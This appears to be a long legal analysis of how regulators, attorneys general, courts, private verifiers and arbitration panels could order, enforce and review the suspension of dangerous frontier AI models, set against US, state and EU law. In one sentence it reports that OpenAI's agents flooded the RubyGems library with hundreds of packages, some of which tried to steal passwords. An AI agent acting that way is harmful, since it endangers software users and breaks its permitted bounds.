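The hearing clause gives the developer a right to the evidence, with no exception for classified material. Section 8 lets the Secretary put such material in an annex for Congress, so the drafters expected some orders to rest on secret intelligence. Read literally, the hearing clause would require the Secretary to show that intelligence to the developer. The government would probably resist this, and Congress should decide in advance how to handle such cases. It could let lawyers with security clearances see the material and let the developer see a summary detailed enough to answer.

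The bill does not say whether the developer may call witnesses or question the government's. The price law also left room for hearings on paper, although its rules allowed an oral hearing if written evidence was not enough. In the hospital case, the judge reviewing the final order would normally consider only the evidence the Secretary had. If the expert never appeared at the hearing, the developer might have no later chance to put the point about the passwords on record. The price law let dealers ask the court to admit evidence they could not reasonably have offered earlier, and Congress could copy that provision.

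Because renewals come without a new hearing, the developer also has no right to see the evidence behind them. By the second renewal, it could be arguing against tests it has never seen, after more than six months under restrictions. A short hearing before each renewal would prevent this.

Developers could get to court sooner under the bill than beef dealers could under the price law. The Administrator could take 90 days after issuing a regulation just to respond to a protest, whereas a developer could bring a full challenge in court after about 45 days at most, if the Secretary issued a final order. After the district court rules, either side has 30 days to appeal, and the appeals court must also hurry. A fixed deadline would be stronger than an instruction to hurry, so a statute could require the court to rule on temporary relief within a week and on the whole case before the first 90 days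 end.

The Secretary, unlike the court, seems free to pause an order. Section 8 mentions orders that the Secretary suspends or stays, but doesn't say when the Secretary should do so. Stone relied on a similar power when he upheld the price law. This power is a weak protection in practice because officials are reluctant to admit mistakes. A judge is better placed to decide, and could keep the restriction on hacking requests while letting the model's other customers return.

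### Where the bill might be unconstitutional

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer that believes it can lawfully keep its model running. The developer leaves the model on for ten days, and the Secretary then withdraws the order without issuing a final one. The Attorney General sues for $100 million. Since section 8 allows ordinary review only after a final order, the developer could owe a fine for disobeying an order that no judge had been able to examine.

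This is the bill's weakest point. In *Yakus*, the Court allowed Congress to choose which court hears a challenge, but assumed that some court would. Stone listed cases in which governments may act first and hold a hearing later, such as destroying unsafe food, but he described all of them as subject to later judicial review. A judge faced with the $100 million claim would probably try to read the bill as allowing the developer to contest the order. If no such reading were possible, the developer would have a strong argument that the penalty was unconstitutional.

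An injunction against the same developer on day 3 would be easier to defend. Stone's examples show that a compelling danger can justify acting before a hearing, and the developer would get its hearing within weeks. The government's position would be weaker if the Secretary had known of the danger for months, because the court might ask why the developer could not have had a hearing first.

The outcome is harder to predict in the case Stone left open, where a developer is already challenging a final order. A court could probably still make the developer switch the model off, since even Rutledge accepted that dealers had to obey prices during their challenges. It is more doubtful that a court could make it pay a large penalty before the reviewing judge has ruled. The *Young* argument is weaker at this stage, because the developer could have sued while obeying and because the bill lets the judge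 choose a small fine. The limits on a stay would probably survive too, since *Yakus* upheld a law under which no court could grant one. The government could not be certain, because Stone stressed the "special circumstances" of wartime inflation.

Congress could remove most of these doubts by borrowing the Superfund law's defence of "sufficient cause" and by letting developers challenge provisional orders immediately. Lenience about fines would make developers more tempted to defy orders, a danger the U.S. Solicitor General saw in 1985 in late challenges. But a defence that only reduces or cancels the fine would not let a developer keep running a dangerous model, because the government could still get an injunction.

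The bill could also send the enforcement case and the review case to the same judge. In the hospital case, that judge could order the company to switch the model off on Thursday without hearing the expert. She could then hear the expert for two days the following week, while the model stayed off, and lift the order if he was right about the passwords.

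## Attorneys general, regulators and courts as enforcers

The judge in the hospital case can order the company to switch its model off only if someone asks her to. In the United States that person is usually the Attorney General, who is often free not to ask. An Attorney General who thinks the passwords were unrealistic can therefore let the company keep its model on without a hearing. Who may start an enforcement case can matter as much as the rules on what the judge may consider.

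### Dividing the three jobs

| Arrangement | Issuer | Who acts against a developer that refuses | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Attorney General, in the federal district court in Washington | The same court, in a separate case |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The same Secretary, or the Attorney General in a district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
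| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission, by fines | The EU's courts |
| A state's lawsuit | A judge | The same judge, usually at the state attorney general's request | A higher court |

If the issuer and the enforcer are separate, a second official has to agree before anyone compels the developer. That can catch a bad order, but it also makes the agency that knows the evidence depend on lawyers who work for someone else. The second official's independence depends on who can dismiss them. The president can dismiss both the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General, so under the FRONTIER Act the two would rarely disagree for long. In California, New York and Illinois, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a real disagreement is more likely.

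Judges depend less on prosecutors when enforcing their own orders. In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a federal judge may appoint a private lawyer to prosecute criminal contempt if the government's prosecutors decline, because courts should not have to rely entirely on another branch to protect their authority. An agency can't appoint a prosecutor for its own orders. Once the Attorney General has obtained an injunction against a developer, a later Attorney General would therefore find it harder to abandon enforcement. The president could still pardon someone for criminal contempt, as President Trump pardoned former Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017.

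### What three states let their officials compel

In California and New York, developers report safety incidents to a state agency, and the attorney general sues those that break the law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers report incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. None of the three laws lets these officials order a developer to stop a model.

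Under SB 53, developers report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which cover unreported incidents, false statements about a developer's framework, and breaches of that framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Office of Emergency Services can't require a follow-up report. It recommends letting the office compel records and testimony, and examine a developer's systems with outside experts. Those changes would help the state find out what went wrong, but officials would still have no power to suspend a model they found dangerous.

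SB 53 strictly requires developers to obey a court order while they appeal it in only one case, whistleblower retaliation. If an employee shows reasonable cause to believe that a developer retaliated against them for reporting a danger, the court must issue an appropriate injunction, which cannot be suspended during an appeal. California's legislature did not give the public equivalent protection from dangerous models.

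New York came closest to creating a power to stop a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original text of the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Legislators replaced that text before it took effect. The new version, which applies from January 1, 2027, drops both the ban and the injunction. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps the new version's penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

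The new version does forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer that had filed one could lawfully run the hospital model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) sets a penalty, after a hearing, of $1,000 for each day a developer operates without a statement, or $365,000 for a year. The state office that collects the statements can write new rules on reporting and publication, but the law does not expressly allow it to write rules on shutdowns.

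The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that one chamber passed before the final Act uses the same penalty limits as New York. It adds failure to obtain the yearly audit to the list of violations and pays the penalties into a fund connected with the attorney general's office, which gives that office a modest financial reason to bring cases. Sending the money to the state's general budget instead would avoid any suspicion about the office's motives.

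All three laws leave other legal remedies in place, so state officials can still ask a judge to restrict a model under older laws. California has done this in its suit against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be only $400,000. A court might count differently, but an injunction or an order to give up profits would probably matter far more to OpenAI.

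New York's attorney general can sue under a general law against deceptive practices, which the state recently strengthened. She normally has to warn the company first and give it ten days to explain in writing why she should not sue, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, by the law firm Hinshaw. She can skip the warning if she is seeking urgent relief and finds that notice would not be in the public interest. In these suits the judge considers the merits before restricting anything, because no official has issued an order for the judge to enforce.

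### The European Commission as issuer and enforcer

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the sole enforcer of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2, 2025, and METR dates the start of enforcement to August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance.

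The Commission can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. Article 93 of the Act then lets it request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the developer's basic duties under the Act
- action to reduce a serious, Europe-wide risk that the Commission's own evaluation has found
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

The last of these is the closest European equivalent to a safety order. The Act calls it a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could owe up to $600 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum daily penalty would reach that amount after 60 days.

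A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. The AI Office may also discuss the risk with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Anthropic's June agreement with the Commerce Department was similar in substance, but it rested on letters, not a published procedure.

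The developer has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The General Court can annul an unlawful withdrawal but can't replace it with a milder measure. It has broader power over fines, because the Act gives it "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase them according to its own view of the case.

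A developer might ignore a withdrawal measure, let the two-month deadline for challenging it pass, and wait until it is fined to argue that the measure was unlawful. In *TWD* (1994), a case about German state aid to a textile company, the Court of Justice held that a company could not attack a Commission decision in a national court after missing an obvious chance to challenge it directly. The EU's judges would probably apply the same principle here and treat the withdrawal as valid, but use their full power over the fine to adjust it if the developer's mistake was understandable.

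If the developer still won't pay, Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a national authority to check only that the Commission's decision is authentic. Collection then follows that country's ordinary civil procedure. A national judge can hear a complaint that the bailiffs behaved improperly, but the network expert's evidence would be irrelevant there. Only the EU's own courts can suspend collection.

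However, Article 299 covers only money, so it doesn't let a French court switch the model off. It also does little against a developer with no European assets, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. The Act's reach is also uncertain for models that a company uses only internally. LawAI explains that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal.

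Letting one body both issue safety orders and punish disobedience removes the risk that a separate prosecutor will block the regulator. But the officials who judged the danger then also decide how hard to punish disobedience, so a developer depends more heavily on the courts to catch mistakes. The AI Act handles this problem reasonably well for fines, but it does less for a developer that obeys a mistaken withdrawal order, since a judge may take months to annul it.

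The Commission can also choose which cases to pursue, and it can only pursue those it knows about. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about what counts as a "serious incident" may partly explain the omission.

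### Declining to enforce

American law gives enforcers wide discretion not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, the prisoners sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them.

Justice Rehnquist wrote that judges should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce. Such a refusal depends on whether someone broke the law, whether the agency would win, and whether the case deserves the agency's limited staff and money. An agency that doesn't act also doesn't coerce anyone, so courts have less to protect people from. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines on when to enforce. The Court left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme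 that it had abandoned its legal duties.

EU courts require slightly more in competition law. In *Automec* (1992), the EU's lower court held that the Commission may set priorities among complaints but must examine each one carefully and give reasons for rejecting it. The AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain about its developer, and these companies could argue that their complaints deserve the same treatment.

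An enforcer who is free to decline a case can judge the order's merits without admitting it. Suppose the developer's lawyers visit the Justice Department on Wednesday evening and hand over the expert's report on the hospital passwords. The Attorney General finds it convincing and never sues. The developer has then won on the merits before an official who heard only one side and may know nothing about hospital networks. The agency can't appeal, and outsiders won't learn whether the Attorney General doubted the danger, thought the model was already off, or was just busy.

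A ban on re-examining orders in court makes this private route more valuable, because the developer has nowhere else to make the argument during enforcement. It also affects whether the developer profits by refusing to comply. If the model earns $5 million a day and the penalty is $10 million a day, refusing is profitable on average whenever the chance of an enforcement case is below 50%, even if the developer would certainly lose that case.

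An Attorney General should still have some discretion not to sue, for example when a developer switches its model off four minutes late. If a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act is plainly mistaken and no court can yet review it, a refusal to sue may be the developer's only quick protection. But this discretion mainly protects companies with good connections, and an official can also use it to pursue only the companies the president dislikes.

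### TikTok in 2025

The US government's treatment of TikTok shows how far an enforcer can go. In April 2024 Congress required the video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of its American business by January 19, 2025. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies could not support the app in the United States after that date. Congress feared that China could collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. ByteDance had still not sold the business when the Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17.

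On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days while his administration decided what to do. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place. He made no such certification but kept extending the pause until a joint venture with majority American ownership took over in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

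The penalties could have reached $850 billion, at up to $5,000 for each of about 170 million American users. Because of this risk, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, when they had received written assurances from the Justice Department. In letters that became public that July, the department told technology companies that they had not violated the law and that it was giving up any claims against them.

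This happened even though the law required the Attorney General to investigate possible violations and to pursue enforcement after finding one. The letters stated that there was no violation, which avoided that duty. The president had weighed the danger from TikTok against the harm of shutting it down, which is a judgment about the merits, and reached a different answer from Congress without having to persuade a court that Congress was wrong.

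TikTok is an imperfect comparison because the ban came from a statute and applied to app stores and hosting companies as well as the app's owner. The ban was also very public. An Attorney General could drop an AI case much more quietly, since the FRONTIER Act would not require the Secretary to publish a provisional order that lapsed.

### Making sure that someone acts

Congress could impose a duty to enforce, and courts sometimes hold officials to such a duty. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a law required the Secretary of Labor to sue over a tainted union election if there was probable cause. The Supreme Court let a losing candidate challenge the Secretary's refusal to sue and let judges review the written reasons for it. But the Court has often read "shall" as leaving officials discretion. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), it held that a mother had no constitutional entitlement to have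 police enforce a restraining order, although Colorado law directed them to make arrests. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states had no standing to complain that the federal government was arresting too few immigrants.

A strict duty also forces officials to bring trivial cases, such as the four-minute one. A narrower duty would have fewer drawbacks. It would give the Attorney General two days either to sue or to publish a reason for not suing. The statute could limit acceptable reasons to those about compliance, such as that the order had lapsed or the model was off. An Attorney General could still give a false reason, as the TikTok letters suggest, but the issuer could rebut it publicly with the server logs.

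Penalties could instead accrue automatically once a developer missed a deadline, without anyone deciding whether to punish. But this would remove judgment where it is most useful. If a forgotten test account reached a suspended model once a day for 30 days, an automatic penalty at the FRONTIER Act's maximum would come to $300 million. A small automatic charge would be fairer, with larger sums left to a court. Someone would still have to collect the charge, and the TikTok law's huge penalties achieved little once the government promised not to seek them.

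Private suits avoid the government's veto. Under the Clean Water Act, people harmed by pollution can sue a polluter for breaking certain agency orders. They have to give 60 days' notice first, and they can't sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Frontier AI laws have mostly rejected this model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which OpenAI denied. The group could publicise its complaint but not sue for the penalty. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their frontier AI laws.

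Private enforcement of safety orders has serious drawbacks. Sixty days' notice is far too long in an emergency, and a plaintiff in federal court has to show a personal injury, which is hard before an attack happens. A rival developer might sue to keep a competitor's model off the market. A private plaintiff would also want to see the evidence, which could include working instructions for breaking into hospitals. Hospitals directly threatened by a suspended model would be better plaintiffs than the public at large, but they should still have to give the Attorney General a day's notice.

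Giving several public bodies the power to enforce is more promising, but their demands can conflict. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users when California filed its case about Hugging Face. One state could win an order to keep detailed records of dangerous conversations while another won an order to delete them. The federal law on children's online privacy limits this problem by barring states from suing a company over a violation while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is suing it for the same one. An AI statute could let state attorneys general enforce a federal order only as the Secretary wrote it, and only while no federal case is pending.

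The simplest backup to the Attorney General is the official who issued the order, the Secretary of Commerce. The FTC generally has to refer a case for civil penalties to the Attorney General, but it can sue in its own name if the Attorney General does not act within 45 days. Congress could give the Secretary the same right after two days. This would not help if the president had told both officials to drop the matter, and it would leave the Secretary's own lawyers to defend any mistake in the order. But the enforcement judge would still decide whether the developer had disobeyed, and a refusal by the Attorney General would no longer end the case.

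## Private verifiers, self-regulatory bodies and contracts

A government may not have enough skilled staff to test every frontier model, and several proposals would give the work to private bodies. Suppose a private verifier, not the agency, had tested the hospital model and told the developer to switch it off. Before enforcing that decision without hearing the network expert, the judge would need to know why it bound the developer. A statute could make it binding, or the developer could have agreed in advance to be bound. American courts require far more review of a private decision when a statute makes it binding than when consent does.

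### What an IVO can require

If an IVO, a verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act, found a weakness in a developer's safety measures, these steps would follow:

| Step | Deadline | Could the developer be fined for not doing it? |
|---|---|---|
| The IVO sends its report, with recommended corrective actions, to the developer and the Commerce Department | At least every six months | No, this is the IVO's job |
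| The developer describes what it has done or intends to do | 14 days after receiving the report | Yes |
| The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate | 7 days after receiving the description | No, this is the IVO's job |
| The developer sends Commerce its own report, including the IVO's opinion | 30 days after receiving the IVO's report | Yes |
| The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report | 30 days after receiving the IVO's report | Yes |
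| The developer carries out the recommendations | None | No |

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists the subsections that a developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking, but omits the one on assessment reports, which is where the recommendations appear. A developer could therefore reply on day 14 that it had done nothing and planned to do nothing. The Attorney General might object that such a reply doesn't describe any "actions", but the bill's drafters seem to have expected refusals. An IVO normally loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected. It can keep the licence by showing that it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them, but the bill doesn't penalize the developer for that failure.

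Two other phrases make this reading less certain. An applicant for a licence must explain its procedure for "prescribing" corrective action, and Commerce must write regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Commerce might rely on the second phrase to make an IVO's recommendations compulsory. A developer would answer, more persuasively, that the corrective action is probably the IVO's own, because the phrase comes from a subsection on licensing IVOs and only an IVO has a licence to lose.

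Refusing would still have consequences. Commerce would see the IVO's opinion, the public would see at least a summary of the report, and Commerce could demand a new assessment at any time. If the danger became imminent, the IVO would have to refer the case for an emergency order. A developer that promised a fix it never intended to make could owe a penalty for misrepresentation. If it meant the promise but later changed its mind, the IVO would have seven days from discovering this to report that the promise was no longer accurate.

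A developer could also make the recommendations binding on itself. Another section of the bill requires it to comply with its own published safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million a day. If the framework promised to carry out every IVO recommendation within ten days, a court could compare the recommendation with what the developer did, without deciding whether the IVO was right. But the developer can change its framework, and the bill requires only that it publish a justification within 30 days after a material change. It could therefore delete the promise on the day an unwelcome recommendation arrived.

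### Private orders with the force of law

Congress could instead let IVOs issue binding orders, but the Constitution makes this difficult. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, federal courts allow a private body to use government power only if it works under a public agency that supervises it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private regulator that oversees stockbrokers in the United States under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most brokers have to belong to it by law, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. FINRA ordered one member, Alpine Securities, to stop certain practices, then accused it of breaking that order thousands of times and began a fast-track case to expel it. Under FINRA's rules, the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it.

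In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington let FINRA's fast-track case against Alpine continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting review had passed. Judge Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the case altogether. The law firm commentary *Piecing Alpine Together*, from Carlton Fields, treats the ruling as limited to one narrow set of circumstances.

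When the SEC reviews an expulsion, it reviews the merits: it decides for itself whether the firm did what FINRA says it did, and it can reduce an excessive penalty. If Congress gave IVOs the power to suspend models, a developer could cite *Alpine* to argue that Commerce must review a suspension before it takes effect. The network expert could then testify in that review while the model stayed in operation. The government could reply that suspending one model is less drastic than expelling a firm from its industry, but that argument is weak if the developer has only one product.

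Horse racing has produced a sharper disagreement. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC supervision. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, accepted that the FTC now controls the rules because it can change any of them. But the Authority could investigate people, search their property, and fine or sue them without asking the FTC.

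The Authority replied that the FTC can review its fines afresh. Duncan thought this review came too late, because a penalty applies during the appeal unless someone suspends it, and a person who settles never reaches the FTC. He described a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. After the Authority's investigators found them, the veterinarian received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban, and the FTC declined to review the penalties. The Authority could also go to court for an injunction without involving the FTC at any stage. An IVO with the power to sue a developer over an unsafe model would have the same problem.

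The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton describing the Authority as "subordinate to" the FTC, which has the final say on rules and enforcement. The court had reasoned in an earlier ruling that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control how the Authority enforces them. In its July note *Off to the Races* (2026), the law firm FBT Gibbons said it expected the dispute to return to the Supreme Court.

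The courts disagree about when the government must act, but they agree that it must be able to overrule the private body. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, an IVO's order could take effect and Commerce could review it afterward. The Fifth Circuit would require Commerce to control the decision from the start. Under either approach, a developer gets a second review of the merits from an agency, though not necessarily from the judge who enforces the order.

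Letting private parties advise an agency is much safer constitutionally than letting them make binding decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency may ask private parties for recommendations if it "retains decision-making power". The case involved a private company that helps calculate what telephone companies must pay into a federal fund. The FCC had 14 days to change the company's figures, which took effect if it did nothing.

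Congress could copy this arrangement by making an IVO's recommendation the Secretary's own order unless the Secretary rejected it within 48 hours. The enforcement judge could then treat it like any other government order. However, the Supreme Court stressed that the private company was "just doing arithmetic", whereas an IVO judges how much danger is acceptable. If nobody at Commerce had read the recommendation, a court might well see the order as the IVO's rather than the Secretary's. Requiring an official to read the IVO's evidence and sign the order would be safer and need not take more than a day.

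### The draft order for a self-regulatory body

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a private regulator for AI modelled on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The new body would report to the SEC and give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. The plan was partly a response to complaints from AI companies that the government's recent interventions, including the June order to Anthropic, had been improvised.

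Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal that week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. The private body's refusal could then keep a model off the market, and the developer could argue that *Alpine* entitled it to government review.

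Officials then drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models and circulated it inside the administration, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. It could still return, since Trump called off the signing of an earlier AI order in late May and then signed a nearly identical one on June 2 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

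Even a signed order would have left the new body much weaker than FINRA. FINRA can punish brokers because an act of Congress requires them to join and obey it, but no act requires AI developers to join such a body. The president could make membership a condition of selling AI to the government, but a developer could then leave by giving up those sales.

A judge who accepts a private body's findings also depends on that body's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. To guard against such conflicts, FINRA has more public governors than industry ones on its board, though the article warns that public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. It recommends that only money from outside the industry fund the writing of safety standards, and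 that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to make sure that problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, so nobody could use it to make a company act if the company ignored its auditor.

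A legislature could reward cooperation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose oversight by one of several competing private bodies authorized by the government. In return, the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. If a developer ignored its private body, the body could presumably withdraw its approval without a court having to compel anyone. The hospital model could stay on, but a hospital could sue the developer after a break-in. This would persuade a developer that feared lawsuits more than it valued the model's revenue, but any other developer could still be running the model on Thursday morning.

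### Why courts enforce arbitration awards

Businesses often agree to have a private arbitrator settle their disputes, and courts enforce the result without asking whether it was right. The main treaty is the New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined. A court in one of those countries may refuse to enforce a foreign award only for a reason on this list:

- A party lacked the legal capacity to agree to arbitration, or the agreement was invalid.
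- The losing side had no proper notice or could not present its case.
- The award decided something the parties had not agreed to arbitrate.
- The arbitrators or the procedure were not what the parties had agreed.
- The award is not yet binding, or a court where it was made has suspended it or set it aside.
- The enforcing country's law does not allow arbitration of that subject.
- Enforcement would violate the enforcing country's public policy.

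The list doesn't include a mistake about the facts or the law. A developer that lost an arbitration over the hospital model could tell the judge that it had received no notice of the hearing, but not that the passwords were unrealistic.

The Convention mainly covers international cases. Two American companies in a domestic dispute would usually rely on the Federal Arbitration Act, which has a similarly short list of grounds for setting aside an award, including corruption, evident bias and refusal to hear important evidence. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the parties can't add to that list by contract. A developer and a safety panel therefore couldn't have a court check for legal errors under the Act, even if both wanted it.

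American courts have enforced private decisions about safety on this basis. Eastern Associated Coal wanted to dismiss James Smith, who drove heavy trucks on public roads, after he tested positive for marijuana a second time. An arbitrator decided that dismissal was too harsh and reinstated him, with a three-month unpaid suspension and random drug tests. The company asked the courts to overturn the award as contrary to public policy. In *Eastern Associated Coal v. Mine Workers* (2000), the Supreme Court enforced it. The Court found no explicit policy in existing law against reinstating such a driver, and it did not decide for itself whether Smith should drive again.

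Courts defer to arbitrators because the parties chose them, but Congress has occasionally required arbitration. Under federal pesticide law, a company can rely on a competitor's safety data to register its own product if it offers to pay for the data, and an arbitrator sets the price if the two can't agree. Courts can review the arbitrator's decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this system in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985) against an objection that only federal judges may decide such disputes. The case gives only slight support to a law making a private safety panel's decisions final, because the arbitrator decided how much one company owed another, not whether a product could stay on the market.

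### Binding a developer to a safety panel

A developer could use arbitration law to make a private safety decision enforceable before any dispute arose. It would need a contract that did five things:

1. Give another party the right to enforce it. This could be an association of hospitals, an insurer or a major customer.
2. Ask the panel a question it can answer, such as whether the model completes more than two break-ins in 500 attempts on an agreed test.
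3. State that the panel's decision is an arbitration award and that a court may enter judgment on it. Otherwise a court might treat the decision as an expert's opinion, which is harder to enforce.
4. Guarantee a hearing within days, where the developer can present its own evidence.
5. Let the panel order the developer to switch the model off, not just to pay damages.

Suppose the developer had signed such a contract with a hospital association. The association could complain to the panel on Monday. The panel could hear the network expert on Tuesday and order the developer to suspend the model on Wednesday, and the association could go to court on Thursday. The judge could turn the award into a judgment without hearing the expert again, and the developer would then be in contempt if it left the model on. If the panel had refused to hear the expert, the developer would have a defence, because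 arbitrators may not refuse to hear important evidence.

Courts often take weeks to confirm an award, so the contract should require the developer to obey the panel in the meantime, much as UK construction law does with an adjudicator's decision. The association could then ask for a temporary injunction. It would have to meet the ordinary test, but the panel's findings would be strong evidence of danger.

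The developer's easiest way out is to persuade the other party to change the contract. An association that depended on the developer for cheap software might agree to drop the suspension clause. The contract could prevent this by requiring someone with no commercial interest in the model to consent to any change, or by giving several independent parties the right to enforce it. A developer might also cancel the contract when it expected the panel to rule against it. The panel's authority should therefore continue for as long as any model released under the contract is in use, even if the developer gives notice to end the contract.

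A contract normally binds only those who sign it, so the developer's subsidiaries would have to sign too, or the developer could move the model to one of them. A developer may also decide that breaking its promise is cheaper than keeping it. The contract can't prevent this by setting an enormous penalty, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a damages clause designed to punish. An order to switch the model off is therefore a more useful remedy than damages.

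The most ambitious version would be a contract among rival developers, each of which would have a strong interest in holding the others to it. Such a contract would also risk breaking competition law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers agreed to boycott shops that sold copied designs and ran their own tribunal to decide which designs were copies. The Supreme Court held that the scheme broke competition law even if copying was wrong. AI developers would have a better reason for their agreement, but they would be safer with a statute that expressly allowed it.

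The developer most likely to ignore a danger is probably the least likely to sign. A government could encourage it to sign by offering a benefit, such as the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes. If the law instead required every developer to sign, the panel's power would no longer rest on real consent, and developers could raise the same constitutional objection Alpine raised against FINRA.

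### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI already has an internal body that can stop a release, the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its chair in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. To reorganize its business in October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to object. Both supervise charities, and both obtained undertakings in return.

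Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the main terms in a statement on October 28, 2025. The committee would stay with the foundation. It could require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair could attend the business's board meetings but not sit on that board. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business could consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that also dealt with safety.

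These terms give the committee more power than an IVO would have under the FRONTIER Act, because the committee can require measures, not just recommend them. That power is clearest for an unreleased OpenAI model. The committee would have to rely on its general power to require safety measures for a model already in use, such as the one in the hospital case, or one that OpenAI uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A company lawyer could argue that "halting the release" doesn't include withdrawing a product or stopping a training run, though "up to and including" suggests that the committee's powers are broad.

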